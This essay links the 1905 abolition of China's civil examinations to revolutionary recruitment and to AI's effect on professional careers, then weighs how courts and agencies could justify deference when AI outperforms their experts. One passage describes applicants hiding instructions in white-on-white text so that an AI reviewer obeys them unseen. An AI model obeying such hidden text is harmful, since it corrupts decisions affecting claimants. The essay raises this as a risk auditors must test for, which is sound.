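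Chinese emperors chose officials by written examination, with interruptions, from AD 605. The 2015 draft of *Elite Recruitment and Political Stability*, by the economists Ying Bai and Ruixue Jia, describes how the system worked under the Qing (1644–1911), the last dynasty. The examinations had three levels. Men took the first in the capital of their prefecture, a district of roughly a million people, and those who passed joined the gentry. They no longer paid taxes, officials could not have them beaten, and they could earn a living by teaching or managing local affairs. Passing the second level qualified them for minor offices, and passing the third qualified them for high ones.

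Far more families could hope for success in the examinations than achieved it. Any man could enter, at any age and as often as he liked. Clerks copied out every essay so that examiners would not recognise the handwriting, and in 1781 the emperor executed 56 officials in one province for selling degrees. At least two million men registered for each first-level examination, and about 30,000 passed, or 1.5 per cent. If a man's chances were the same each time, ten attempts over 15 years would have given him about a 14 per cent chance of joining the gentry. One estimate, based on a single region, is that 30 to 40 per cent of households owned enough land to support a candidate. Clans also paid for promising boys from poor families.

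The government fixed the number of men who could pass the exam in each prefecture. Each county got a quota, most often 8, 12, 15 or 20, and the prefecture got an extra quota for its counties to compete over. The quotas stayed the same from 1724 until a civil war in the 1850s, when the government raised them to reward districts that helped it fight. It revised them in 1873 and did not change them again. Because the quotas were not adjusted for changes in population, a man's chance of joining the elite depended heavily on where he was born.

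Reformers blamed the examination for China's defeats by foreign powers because it tested the Confucian classics and ignored science and engineering. In January 1904 the court agreed to phase it out over ten years. Then Japan, which had modernised its schools, defeated Russia in war, and on 2 September 1905 the Empress Dowager Cixi abolished all three levels at once. Jia's *Did the End of China's Examination System Spur Its Revolution?* describes its replacement as less transparent. The government favoured men who had studied abroad and gave them titles like the old ones. Many gentry families could afford to send a son overseas, but few commoners could.

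### Where the revolutionaries came from

If abolition drove people to revolt, more rebels should have come from the places that lost the most. Bai and Jia (2016), in *Elite Recruitment and Political Stability*, tested this on 262 prefectures. They used the membership lists of six revolutionary organisations, which came to light after the revolution, to identify the home prefectures of 1,277 people who had joined between 1900 and 1906. They then recorded whether anyone from each prefecture had joined in each year.

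They then used a method called difference-in-differences. As an invented example, suppose prefecture A had twice as many examination places per head as prefecture B. Before 1905, A had a 7 per cent chance of producing a revolutionary in any given year, and B had a 6 per cent chance. Afterwards the figures were 40 and 31 per cent. The gap grew from one percentage point to nine, so the method attributes eight points to abolition. The real result was about the same size. According to the 2015 draft, a prefecture one standard deviation higher on the logarithmic scale of places per head, which means about twice as many places, was 7.7 percentage points more likely to produce a revolutionary in a given year after abolition. The average chance over the whole period was about 16 per cent.

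This figure seems to have carried over into the published version. The supplement to the 2016 article includes estimates of 7 to 8 points that also allow for foreign influence. In its year-by-year results, quotas made no clear difference from 1901 to 1904, then a large one in 1905. The effect in 1906 is less certain, because in one of the two estimates with a full set of controls it could be due to chance.

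The 1905 effect may not be due to the decree, because the largest revolutionary organisation was officially founded that August, a few weeks earlier, and many of the year's recruits might have joined anyway. Bai and Jia therefore checked when its members joined. Recruits who joined after the decree of 2 September were more likely to come from prefectures with many places, but the quarter or so of 1905 recruits who joined before it were not.

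Bai and Jia also studied the revolution itself. After rebels succeeded in the city of Wuchang on 10 October 1911, uprisings spread across the country, and a Tokyo newspaper published a map of them on 3 November. On average, 16 per cent of prefectures appeared on the map, and those with twice as many places per head were about 5 percentage points more likely to appear. The published article reports the same pattern, but the evidence is weaker than for membership. The map covers a single moment, so there is no earlier period to compare it with, and in the draft the estimate becomes only marginally significant once Bai and Jia allow for differences such as city size.

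### Checking that the examination was the cause

Bai and Jia used the Boxer Rebellion of 1899–1901, a violent movement against foreigners and Christians, to check whether prefectures with large quotas were simply more rebellious. Most Boxers were landless peasants, who had little to do with the examination. Quotas did not predict where the Boxers were active, even within northern China, where most of them were. This is good evidence that these prefectures were not more rebellious in general, but weaker evidence that their educated men were not, because few educated men were Boxers.

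The other check uses the number of small rivers in each district. Counties usually grew up around rivers, but a county with many rivers was expensive to run, so districts with many small rivers tended to have more counties. Since every county got its own quota, these districts also got more places. For example, Qingzhou and Xuzhou covered the same area and had about four million people each. Qingzhou had 21 small rivers, 11 counties and 195 places, while Xuzhou had 18 small rivers, eight counties and 167 places. It is hard to see how three extra small rivers could have made people more revolutionary in 1905 except by adding places.

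Bai and Jia found no clear connection between small rivers and transport, crops or weather disasters, which might have affected revolt by routes other than quotas. When they used only the differences in quotas that rivers account for, the estimated effect roughly doubled. They suggest that places with good political connections had more quotas and also did better under the new system, which would have hidden part of the harm in the simpler comparison. Alternatively, the effect may have been unusually large in the kind of district where rivers influenced quotas. Either way, the checks make the basic finding hard to dismiss.

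### Men who had hoped to pass

Bai and Jia think the revolutionaries were mostly commoners who had lost their chance of rising, not members of the existing elite. They argue that people put up with an unequal society if they or their sons might reach the top. Suppose gentry status is worth 1,000 silver coins to a young man, who thinks he has a 14 per cent chance of getting it under the dynasty and 20 per cent under a republic. A successful revolution is worth 60 coins to him. If abolishing the exams cuts his chance under the dynasty to 2 per cent, a successful revolution is worth 180.

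In Bai and Jia's model, he also cares how many others will join and how easily they can cooperate. This fits their finding that quotas had a smaller effect in prefectures where people spoke several dialects.

Three pieces of evidence support the explanation. First, prospects changed. In 1904, prefectures with more places per head also sent more newcomers into the national elite. By 1907, when foreign study counted instead, this link was half as strong and might have been due to chance. Second, the numbers of senior officials and holders of the highest degree in each prefecture did not explain the effect of entry-level places on the number of revolutionaries after 1905, as they should have if the existing elite had led the revolt. Third, the median age in the largest revolutionary organisation was 24, about the average age of men with the first degree.

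Bai and Jia also considered whether the dynasty was getting weaker, but found that tax revenues did not fall in the provinces with more places. Foreign ideas were a more plausible explanation, but they can't account for the change after 1905. Prefectures that sent more students to Japan produced more revolutionaries, but this was as true before 1905 as after it.

The distinction between aspirants and degree-holders is less certain than the rest of this account. Prefectures with more entry-level places also had more men who had passed the first level and, after 1905, had no second level to try for. Bai and Jia counted the few holders of the top degree but not these lower gentry, so a 24-year-old who had just passed and one who expected to pass next time would look the same in their data. The term "would-be elites" in the published abstract fits both.

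### Gentry with less to lose

Abolition also seems to have changed how the existing gentry behaved. Hao, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *The Making of Bad Gentry*, studied protests against local elites between 1902 and 1911. These elites collected extra taxes to pay for local public goods. The state supervised them and could bar a man caught stealing from competing for higher status.

A member of the gentry might be able to pocket 100 coins meant for repairing a dyke, with a one in five chance that the magistrate would find out. If being caught would end his hopes of a higher degree, and those hopes are worth 1,000 coins to him, stealing costs him 200 on average, so he leaves the money alone. Once the examinations are abolished in 1905, he has no such hopes to lose, so stealing pays unless there is some other punishment. Consistent with this, prefectures where the prospects of promotion had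 been better had more protests against elites after abolition.

Hao and colleagues could not observe bad local government directly, so they use protests as a stand-in for it. But if Bai and Jia are right, commoners in the same prefectures also had more reason to be angry, and might have protested even if elites behaved no worse than before. The protests could also reflect both worse government and greater anger.

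This mechanism may apply to modern professions more directly than the revolution does. A lawyer who steals from a client risks losing her licence, and that threat weakens as the licence loses value. If AI halves what she can expect to earn over her career, it also halves what she loses by being struck off. Similarly, if software does most of the senior work in a tax office and hardly anyone is promoted, the office loses one way of keeping junior staff honest. Regulators could replace the lost incentive with closer inspection or heavier fines, but only if they notice the loss.

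### Prospects and jobs in 2026

Like the examination candidates of 1905, young mathematicians train for years for a small number of prestigious posts. Three doctoral students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from about 60 institutions, mostly in the United States, and published the results on 29 October 2026. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* reports that 70 per cent said they had become less likely over the previous few months to continue in academic mathematics. Only 9 per cent had become more likely, according to Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*.

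The question about continuing in mathematics did not mention AI, so other worries may have affected the answers. Powell (2026), in *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S.*, reports that fewer young American researchers plan academic careers amid changes to research funding and the treatment of international students. But when the mathematicians were asked directly about AI, 76 per cent expected its advances to make a permanent academic post harder to get, and 7 per cent expected the opposite. The mathematicians' survey was voluntary, and worried people may have been more likely to respond.

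Although 81 per cent of the mathematicians had considered changing their plans because of AI, only 8 per cent had decided to. Romero reports that 77 per cent felt less motivated to do research. Discouraged mathematicians seem more likely to leave quietly for another job than to rebel. Few failed scholars in 1905 could move to another job.

There is little sign so far that AI has destroyed the prospects of American graduates in general. *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026) reports Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures showing 5.2 per cent unemployment among recent graduates in the November update, down from 5.7 per cent in the first quarter (Quartz, 2026). Meanwhile, the share in jobs that don't usually require a degree rose slightly, from 41.5 to 42.5 per cent. That leaves a lot of people disappointed, but many American graduates worked in such jobs long before chatbots.

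*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026, when new graduates start looking for work. The comparisons were with earlier summers, older graduates and young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking added nearly two percentage points to the unemployment rate but did not change the conclusion. TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026) notes that a recent Stanford study reached a different result, so the question isn't settled.

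Graduates' own view of the job market is bleaker than these figures. Gaines (2026) reports in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* that many graduates say AI is making it harder to find a job, while economists are less sure. The graduates' view can matter politically even if it is wrong. Most of the men who registered in 1904 would never have passed, so abolition took away a hope rather than a job. Employment statistics would have missed that loss, and they could miss a similar one now.

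### Too many graduates for too few posts

The complexity scientist Peter Turchin has a general theory of such losses. He uses "elite overproduction" to describe a society with more people who want elite positions than positions to give them. In his account, the number of candidates keeps growing while the number of positions does not, and some of the losers turn against the system and offer to lead other discontented people. AI could have the same effect by reducing the number of positions. If 100 law graduates compete for 60 good posts, 40 miss out, but if AI does half of that work and only 30 posts remain, 70 miss out.

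Many historians doubt that societies follow patterns regular enough for this kind of theory. It is also unclear who counts as an aspiring member of the elite. A graduate working in a café may want power, or may just want a better salary. If researchers can decide who counts after a revolt, the theory will seem to fit nearly any revolt.

The Chinese case only partly supports Turchin. Hong Xiuquan, who led the enormous Taiping Rebellion of the 1850s, had repeatedly failed the examination. But more than 60 men failed for every one who passed, and the dynasty lasted for generations with that degree of overproduction. The number of losers therefore cannot explain why recruitment to revolutionary groups changed in September 1905, when losers could no longer try again. This suggests that people may tolerate long odds in a contest they think is fair, and that a government takes a bigger risk by ending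 the contest than by letting too many people enter it.

The economists Filipe Campante and Davin Chor (2012), whom Bai and Jia cite, argue that an important cause of the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in Tunisia in December 2010, was a lack of economic opportunities for increasingly well-educated people. Schooling had raised their expectations and the economy did not keep up, whereas in China the government had abolished the exams that led to office. A country that keeps expanding its universities while AI reduces the demand for graduates could end up in a position similar to that of the Arab Spring countries without anyone deciding that it should.

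Graduate unemployment did not bring down every Arab government. Jordan and Morocco also had many jobless graduates, and their kings stayed in power. In Tunisia and Egypt, decades of police abuse and corruption gave protesters other reasons to want their presidents gone. Frustrated graduates seem to make a revolt easier to organise, but they are probably not enough to cause one.

### How displaced professionals might respond

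Jason Anastasopoulos, whose argument about automated majoritarianism came up earlier, expects populist politicians to recruit skilled workers whom AI displaces. In Gultasli's interview, he says that labour displacement almost always causes a backlash, and gives the example of the Luddites, who smashed textile machinery in early nineteenth-century England. The Luddites did not bring down the British government. He also says that populists who win office on such a backlash often fail to deliver, and may even help the companies they campaigned against.

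In a democracy, displaced professionals have better options than revolt. Bai and Jia point out that ordinary people in imperial China had few ways other than rebellion to express discontent. A lawyer today can vote, sue, or join a professional association experienced in lobbying. I expect lawyers and doctors to first demand laws that reserve work for people with licences, much as Posner's linen weavers got their charter from the duke. Such laws would slow the use of AI and might annoy the public, but demanding them is ordinary politics. The danger would grow if the professionals lost that fight and a party promised to reverse the result by breaking the rules.

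AI may also reach professionals too gradually to provoke them all at once. Cixi ended the examinations with a single decree, and a village diarist in northern China heard about it within about a week. Junior lawyers will face no such decree. Some law firms will hire fewer trainees, and those who miss out may blame the firms, the AI companies or themselves. Expectations can still fall within months, as the mathematicians' did, but the mathematicians have no obvious official to be angry with.

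Modern societies also offer more than one way to advance. Someone who gives up on an academic career can go into business, engineering or politics, whereas a classical scholar in 1905 had spent his youth memorising texts that no longer qualified him for much. AI could shrink this difference because it affects many occupations at once, while earlier technologies usually affected one trade at a time. For example, a mathematician who moves into software because AI proves theorems will find that AI also writes software.

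Even for China, the evidence cannot show whether the dynasty would have survived if Cixi had kept the examination. Bai and Jia compare prefectures within the same province and year. This removes the influence of anything that affected them all, such as lost wars and hatred of the ruling Manchu minority, but it would also remove any effect of abolition that every prefecture felt equally. The estimates therefore show only where the extra revolutionaries came from. Only 1,277 revolutionaries are recorded for 1900–06, in a country of more than 300 million people, and a group that small can usually start a revolution only against a government that is already weak.

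The comparison with 1905 is closest in countries that don't hold competitive elections and where many graduates still aspire to government jobs. China is again such a country, and millions of people apply to take its civil service examination each year. If its government gave most junior posts to AI, people who had hoped for those posts could blame an official body for the decision, but they couldn't express their resentment in an election.

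Such a government might hope to use AI to find troublemakers before they organise. Anastasopoulos thinks this could backfire, because a system that correctly flags 100 opponents may also flag 100,000 harmless people, some of whom become opponents as a result. In Henan province, officials falsely marked people as COVID-positive to stop them protesting over a banking scandal, and public outrage forced the government to retreat. If a government makes its system less sensitive to reduce these false flags, it misses more real opponents. Anastasopoulos expects AI to help stabilise democracies, as long as they don't replace every layer of government with it, and to destabilise authoritarian states at least for a time.

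A government that has to cut posts can still learn from Cixi's mistake. The 1904 plan would have given families ten years to adjust, but the 1905 decree gave them no time and replaced an open contest with one that favoured people rich enough to study abroad. If AI reduces the number of new officials needed each year from 2,000 to 200, the government can still fill those posts through a competition that anyone may enter as often as they like.

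## What could justify deference to institutions when AI knows more

A judge's law degree gives a litigant two reasons to accept her ruling. It shows that she is qualified for the office and suggests that she knows the law better than the litigant does. If an AI system on the litigant's phone knows the law better than the judge, the second reason disappears, and the court has to offer something else to deserve obedience.

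Institutions already use five things that could justify deference when AI knows more than their experts: a published record of results that outsiders have audited, a human who reviews the AI's work and signs it, a hearing with reasons and a right of appeal, a mandate from voters, and consent given in a contract. A court that only wanted people to feel satisfied could do less, since the human-washing experiment found that a reviewer who barely looks at the AI's work is enough to satisfy most people.

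### An audited record

A benefits office could publish how many of its decisions are wrong and pay an outside body to check the count. Claimants could then see whether the office does better than the chatbot on their phones. Under Raz's theory of authority, this record would be better evidence than the staff's credentials that claimants should defer to the office.

The US government's testing of facial recognition is the clearest working example of public testing of AI. Guha and colleagues' similar public tester for legal AI was still only a proposal in 2026.

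AI systems are easier to audit than people in one respect, because an office can rerun 1,000 settled cases whenever its supplier changes the model, while no judge would sit the same exam every month. The office has to repeat the test after each change because the earlier results are for a system it no longer uses.

An AI's track record can also become unreliable while the model stays the same, because applicants learn to game the model. Engel describes an applicant who types an instruction to the AI in white letters on a white background, so that the machine reads it and the official does not. Suppose an AI gets 50 of 1,000 honest applications wrong. If half of the hidden instructions work, 20 applicants using them would add about ten mistakes, and 200 would add about 100. An audit of old files, written before anyone expected a machine to read them, would miss this, so auditors have to sample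 new cases as well.

Engel adds that transparency can also hurt, as it seems to have done in Iceland, because occasional mistakes become widely known.

### A human who reviews and signs

Judges have long signed drafts written by other people. Jeffrey Ehrlich, a lawyer who argues appeals in California, traces the practice to Horace Gray, the Supreme Court justice who hired the first law clerk. Federal appeals judges can now hire four. Ehrlich (2026), in *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?*, suggests that AI could be the next and fastest kind of clerk. Westlaw, the dominant American legal research service, already advertises a tool that it says shows lawyers the analysis of both sides' briefs "that judges can see".

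The weakness, as Ehrlich also points out, is that courts want AI because they are short of time, and a judge who is too busy to write a draft probably won't have time to check one.

In yes-or-no cases, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit, checking an AI's decisions improves accuracy only if more than half of the reviewer's overrides correct errors. Suppose an AI decides 1,000 cases and gets 900 right, and a reviewer overrides 60 of its decisions. If the AI was wrong in 24 of those cases and right in the other 36, she fixes 24 errors and makes 36 new ones. The office ends up with 888 right decisions (900 + 24 − 36), 12 fewer than without her review.

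Overriding a yes-or-no decision corrects an error if the decision was wrong and creates one if it was right, so review improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are correct. This reviewer needed at least 31 correct overrides out of 60 and made 24, so her review added 12 errors overall. She isn't careless, though. The AI gets one case in ten wrong, so someone who overrode 60 decisions at random would fix only about six errors, a quarter as many as she did.

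Reviewing gets harder as the AI improves, since there are fewer errors to find. The reviewer overrode 24 per cent of the AI's wrong answers and 4 per cent of its right ones. The table keeps those two rates fixed and changes only the AI's accuracy.

| Right decisions by the AI alone, out of 1,000 | Errors she fixes | Errors she makes | Right decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 48 | 32 | 816 |
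| 900 | 24 | 36 | 888 |
| 975 | 6 | 39 | 942 |

A human reviewer stops being useful once the AI is about 86 per cent accurate. Real reviewers might override the AI less often as they learned how good it was, but taken far enough, this leads to a reviewer who never overrides it. With her, 900 of 1,000 decisions are correct, compared with 888 for a more conscientious colleague. But she checks nothing, and the 100 wrong decisions go out with a qualified person's signature on them.

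An office can plant errors to find out which kind of reviewer it has. Airports test baggage screeners by adding images of weapons to the scans. A court could add 50 rulings with known mistakes to a reviewer's pile, and a reviewer who never overrides would approve all 50.

Real review costs money. Suppose a better reviewer spends an hour on each of the 1,000 files and makes 60 overrides, of which 42 fix errors and 18 introduce them. The office then gets 924 decisions right instead of 900. At £60 an hour the review costs £60,000, or £2,500 for each extra right decision, which is far too much for parking fines but cheap for prison sentences. If the office could tell in advance which 200 files were doubtful, for example because a second AI disagreed with the first, and if all her overrides fell among them, reviewing only those files would cut the cost to £500 per extra right decision.

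Counting all mistakes equally can also understate the value of review. Suppose the first reviewer saved 24 people from wrongful jailing, and her 36 new mistakes were all wrongful releases. A court that considers a wrongful jailing twice as bad as a wrongful release would find her review beneficial, because it removes 48 units of harm and adds 36.

Ehrlich thinks human judges mainly add conscience, the capacity to see that a legally correct result is unacceptable and to look for a lawful way around it. Ehrlich thinks AI is at least as good as judges at the other parts of fairness, such as applying the law faithfully and having no stake in the outcome, provided that somebody checks its work. Judges exercise conscience quietly, by finding an ambiguity in a statute or a factual difference from an earlier case. Doing so openly is risky. After the California judge Anthony Kline wrote in 1997 that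 he would not follow a precedent he thought destructive, the state's judicial commission began disciplinary proceedings against him.

Ehrlich concedes that this kind of resistance is uneven and hard to hold to account. The judges who went easier on a likeable war-crimes defendant may have thought they were following their consciences. An AI could also flag harsh results without feeling anything about them. But somebody would still have to decide whether to act on the flag, and a reviewer with one minute per file won't make that decision.

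### What the law requires of human decision-makers

People in the European Union already have some legal right to a human decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly agreed to, or that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can still demand that a human step in and can contest the decision.

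The word "solely" seems to give institutions a reason to appoint a nominal reviewer. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency Schufa. Schufa argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. In *Engineered Autopoiesis*, a critique of proposals to automate law, Markou (2026) counts this among several recent cases in which judges and inquiries have begun to deal with such systems.

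Article 22 may change, because the European Commission proposed amending it in November 2025 as part of a larger package. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objected that the amendment would weaken the article. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early draft of the member states' position left the amendment out. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that the European Parliament should settle its own in February and that negotiations start only after that. Article 22 stands as written until the negotiations finish.

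The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including AI that helps courts interpret facts and law and AI that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits. Whoever uses such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Under the Act's preamble, AI may support judges, but a human must make the final decision.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, mainly because the technical standards were late.

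| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 on automated decisions | 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act duties for AI in courts, benefits, hiring and policing | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| AI Act duties for AI in medical devices | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |
| AI Act duties for public authorities' systems already in use by the starting date | 2 August 2030 |

The law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, gives the 2030 date for public authorities' systems in general. But in the regulation, that date appears in a paragraph about systems already on the market, so a ministry that installs a newly developed system in 2028 would probably have to comply immediately. A ministry that installs a system now could run it for more than three years before the AI Act requires a competent overseer, although Article 22 would apply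 throughout.

### A hearing, reasons and an appeal

A hearing lets the person with the most to lose check the court's reasoning. One California appeal court, Division Two of the Fourth Appellate District, sends both sides a tentative opinion in every appeal, and they argue against it a month or two later. Ehrlich has heard its judges discuss these opinions as though someone outside the room had written them, which is probably true, since research attorneys do much of the drafting. Ehrlich suggests that courts could openly let AI write the tentative opinion and then ask the lawyers what it got wrong, though this was still only a suggestion in January 2026.

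This replacement justifies deference without requiring the decision-maker to know most. In *How should AI knowledge be governed?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that teachers' judgements carry authority, even though teachers are sometimes wrong, because their mistakes can be challenged and corrected. A pupil who thinks the teacher has marked her wrongly can ask another teacher or look in the textbook, and get the mark corrected.

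Markou makes a similar argument about law, whose legitimacy, he says, depends on "structured friction": time, reasons and room to argue about what a rule means. He criticizes *The Legal Singularity* (2023), in which Abdi Aidid and Benjamin Alarie welcome the prospect of a legal system that answers practically any question immediately. They reply to critics of this kind that uncertainty favours whoever can afford lawyers. Markou accepts that courts are slow, expensive and unequal, but objects that automation would move the real choices into software contracts, training data and thresholds, which are even less accessible to ordinary people than courts.

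An appeal is also supposed to change later cases. When a higher court overrules a precedent, every lower court has to follow the new ruling. Markou quotes the computer scientist Reuben Binns, who observes that correcting one case does not change a machine-learning system in this way, because new data "adds to, but does not overrule the model globally". This is a good objection to a risk score calculated from thousands of past cases, but a weaker one to a language model, which an office can instruct to follow the new ruling, provided that it checks that the model does.

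Appeals fail when they leave the work of proving an error to people who can't do it. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government averaged people's yearly income to guess what they had earned each fortnight, and demanded repayment from many who owed nothing. People could object, but they often needed payslips from years earlier. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023.

Most errors never reach an appeal. Suppose an office gets 100 of 1,000 claims wrong, refusing 50 people it should have paid and paying 50 it should have refused. The people who were wrongly paid have no reason to appeal. If one in five of the wrongly refused appeals and wins, the office corrects ten of its 100 mistakes. Appeals give justice to the people who bring them, but they are a poor way to find out how often the machine is wrong. Offices also face the opposite problem, the flood of AI-written complaints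 described earlier.

### A mandate and someone to dismiss

German constitutional law, as Engel describes it, requires a statute for any interference with freedom or property. It also requires officials whose appointment traces back to parliament. Parliament can pass a statute that lets an AI system act, but the rule on appointments is harder to meet because nobody appoints an AI system to an office or can dismiss it from one.

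Germany has already partly dealt with this. Since 2017, section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act has allowed a machine to issue an administrative decision with no human involved, but only if a legal provision permits it and the rules leave no discretion. The legislature both authorises the machine and settles the outcome, leaving officials nothing to decide. That would cover a fixed allowance that depends on a child's age, but not a judgement about what counts as "suitable work".

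Engel also mentions that in exceptional cases German practice lets private bodies exercise public power if there is an explicit justification, and that superior expertise can be one. A government could argue that AI's better record shows such expertise. The record would then be a reason for parliament to delegate the power, and parliament could take it back.

A mandate achieves little if the AI does not follow elected officials' instructions. Engel and two colleagues gave four language models moral dilemmas in which one person dies to save five. In two of the three dilemmas, Claude mostly refused to sacrifice the one, while Gemini, Llama and Mistral were willing to. The researchers then told the models which moral theory to follow. Gemini's answers changed readily and Mistral's somewhat, but Llama's hardly changed, and Claude's were difficult to change with utilitarian instructions. Newer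 models may follow such instructions better, but a minister who changes a policy would still have to test whether the AI's decisions change with it.

Dismissing the minister also leaves the model in place. Engel points out that private companies, nearly all American or Chinese, own the leading models, so some power over public decisions moves to them. For the threat of dismissal to be effective, a government needs a contract that lets it replace the supplier, and staff who could run the office in the meantime.

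Having a say seems to make people more willing to comply, but possibly not for the reason democrats hope. In a laboratory experiment that Engel describes, students earned money through a dull task and owed 30 per cent of it in tax, which went to one of ten organisations. They could pay to replace a random choice of recipient with a system in which their votes counted. The more influence each student had, the more they would pay for it and the more honestly they paid the tax. Most believed, correctly, that other students would choose recipients they approved of. Engel concludes that they wanted a vote mainly as a way to get the result they wanted. If so, a mandate will do less for obedience where people expect to be outvoted, as the swings in partisan trust in the CDC suggest.

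### Consent by contract

Two companies can agree that a private arbitrator will settle any dispute between them. The US Federal Arbitration Act requires courts to enforce such agreements, with limited exceptions, and lets the parties decide how to choose the arbitrator. The losing side has to accept the result because it signed the agreement, so the arbitrator doesn't need a degree or more knowledge than a judge.

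Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025), in *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It*, present Arbitrus, an AI system that takes over the arbitrator's whole job. Kieffaber is the lawyer who imagined the state-run Judge.AI, and Gandall and McLaren run the company that sells Arbitrus. The three writers say it cuts the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to a flat $10,000. But in their example of a dispute worth less than $75,000, a human arbitrator charges $10,500 for 21 hours at $500 an hour, which is hardly more than the flat fee. They also say of this example that Arbitrus could do the work for half the cost.

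Gandall and colleagues tested the system on 100 invented disputes and graded the results themselves. They found no made-up material, no incomplete answers and two sources that did not support the text. These scores measure whether an opinion is well documented, but a well-documented opinion can still reach the wrong result. Even for the kinds of failure that never appeared, 100 tests cannot rule out a true rate of up to about 3 per cent, or 300 failures in 10,000 disputes. The results would be much more persuasive if they came from testers with no commercial interest in the system.

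Arbitrus's sellers say it has been on the market since early 2025, but they have held back Judge.AI's advance rulings on planned actions. American courts can set aside an award if the arbitrator was clearly partial, and advising one side beforehand might count as clear partiality. In Europe, AI that assists arbitrators in the same way it assists judges will come under the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems in December 2027.

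Consent is a good justification for deferring to an AI arbitrator when both sides could have refused, but not when a job applicant or phone customer clicks to accept terms she can't change. Gandall and colleagues expect private AI arbitration to outcompete public courts, in what they call the "Arbitration State". If every bank and employer used the same arbitration clause, refusing it would mean doing without a bank account or a job. A phone company with 500 disputes a year would also choose the arbitrator, and a customer with one dispute would have no say in the choice. The company could afford to test 50 versions of its argument on a model similar to the arbitrator's and submit the one that did best.

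A contract between adults cannot settle what happens to someone who never signed it. The father in the custody case and his former wife could agree to let an AI divide their savings, but their child would not be a party to an agreement about where she lives.

### Credentials that prove understanding

All five replacements need people who understand what the AI has done: the auditor, the reviewer, the judge at the hearing, the minister's staff, and the lawyer who advises on the contract. A credential that certified this understanding would still be useful, and theoretical computer scientists are trying to develop one.

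STOC is one of the leading conferences in theoretical computer science, and a paper there helps a young researcher get a job. The STOC 2027 program committee writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write a paper on an important problem without understanding it. Authors and reviewers may still use AI, but experimental rules limit each author to five submissions, publish submissions with the authors' names, and require a video in which an author explains the work. The last two conferences drew about 800 submissions each, and the public list for 2027 had 1,665 in November 2026. Submissions therefore roughly doubled despite the rules, though they might have risen more without them.

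In *How Will We Judge?* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes that some theory professors also urged hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, along with any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them.

A published theorem used to show that its author could prove hard things and understood the proof. Now it may show neither. The video and the interview are attempts to test the author's understanding directly. The video is the weaker test because an author can rehearse a script that an AI wrote. Answers to live questions are harder to fake, but interviews take up the time of people who understand the subject.

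Doctors and judges would need a somewhat different test, since explaining a correct answer is easier than spotting a wrong one. A licensing board could give candidates 40 AI diagnoses, ten of them wrong, and ask which they would override. Suppose a candidate overrides eight of the wrong ones and three of the right ones. Eight of her 11 overrides would be correct on this test, but the AI she works with may be right 95 per cent of the time. If she overrode right and wrong diagnoses at the same rates over 1,000 patients, she would fix 40 errors and introduce 95. The board would have to penalise her much more heavily for the three false alarms than for the two misses, or certify her only for the doubtful cases.

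### Which replacement suits which institution

| | Main justification | What has to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | A hearing, reasons and an appeal before a human judge | Audited tests on technical points of law; contracts for disputes between companies |
| Medicine | An audited record, and the patient's consent each time | A doctor who examines the patient and answers for mistakes |
| Civil service | A statute, and an official whom a minister can dismiss | An audited record that separates typical from unusual claims; an appeal |
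| Central banks and similar bodies | A mandate that legislators can change | Published forecasts next to an AI's |

Courts can't rely mainly on a track record, because the hardest parts of their work, such as sentencing, have no agreed right answers to score them against. They can still give the losing side reasons and a chance to answer them, and a judge can refuse to sign a ruling. The Riverside court's tentative opinions look like the easiest improvement available, whether or not an AI writes them. An hour of a judge's time makes sense for a prison sentence or a custody order, but much less for a missed deadline, where an audited machine with a right of appeal would probably serve people better.

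Audited records work best in medicine, because doctors can often find out later what was wrong with the patient. Consent also works better there than in arbitration, because a patient can refuse each treatment separately and go elsewhere. A hospital that insists on a doctor's review should publish how often doctors' overrides of the AI turn out to be right. If fewer than half are right, the review leaves patients worse off unless the mistakes it prevents are more serious than the ones it causes.

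The German rule is a sensible starting point for the civil service. It lets machines make the decisions that the statute fully determines and leaves the rest to officials. Somebody in the office has to compare the appeals with one another, because ten similar complaints may be the only sign of an error that affects 100 people.

Central banks have no claimant to hear and nobody who signs a contract, and making governors too easy to dismiss would defeat the purpose of an independent bank. Central banks could instead publish an AI's forecast next to their own and explain every departure from it. The public could then judge governors as it would judge a reviewer, by whether their departures made the forecasts better or worse. If a bank departed from the AI's forecast at perhaps three of its eight interest-rate meetings a year, it would take a decade to collect 30 departures, and even if 18 of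 them improved the forecast, that could easily be luck.
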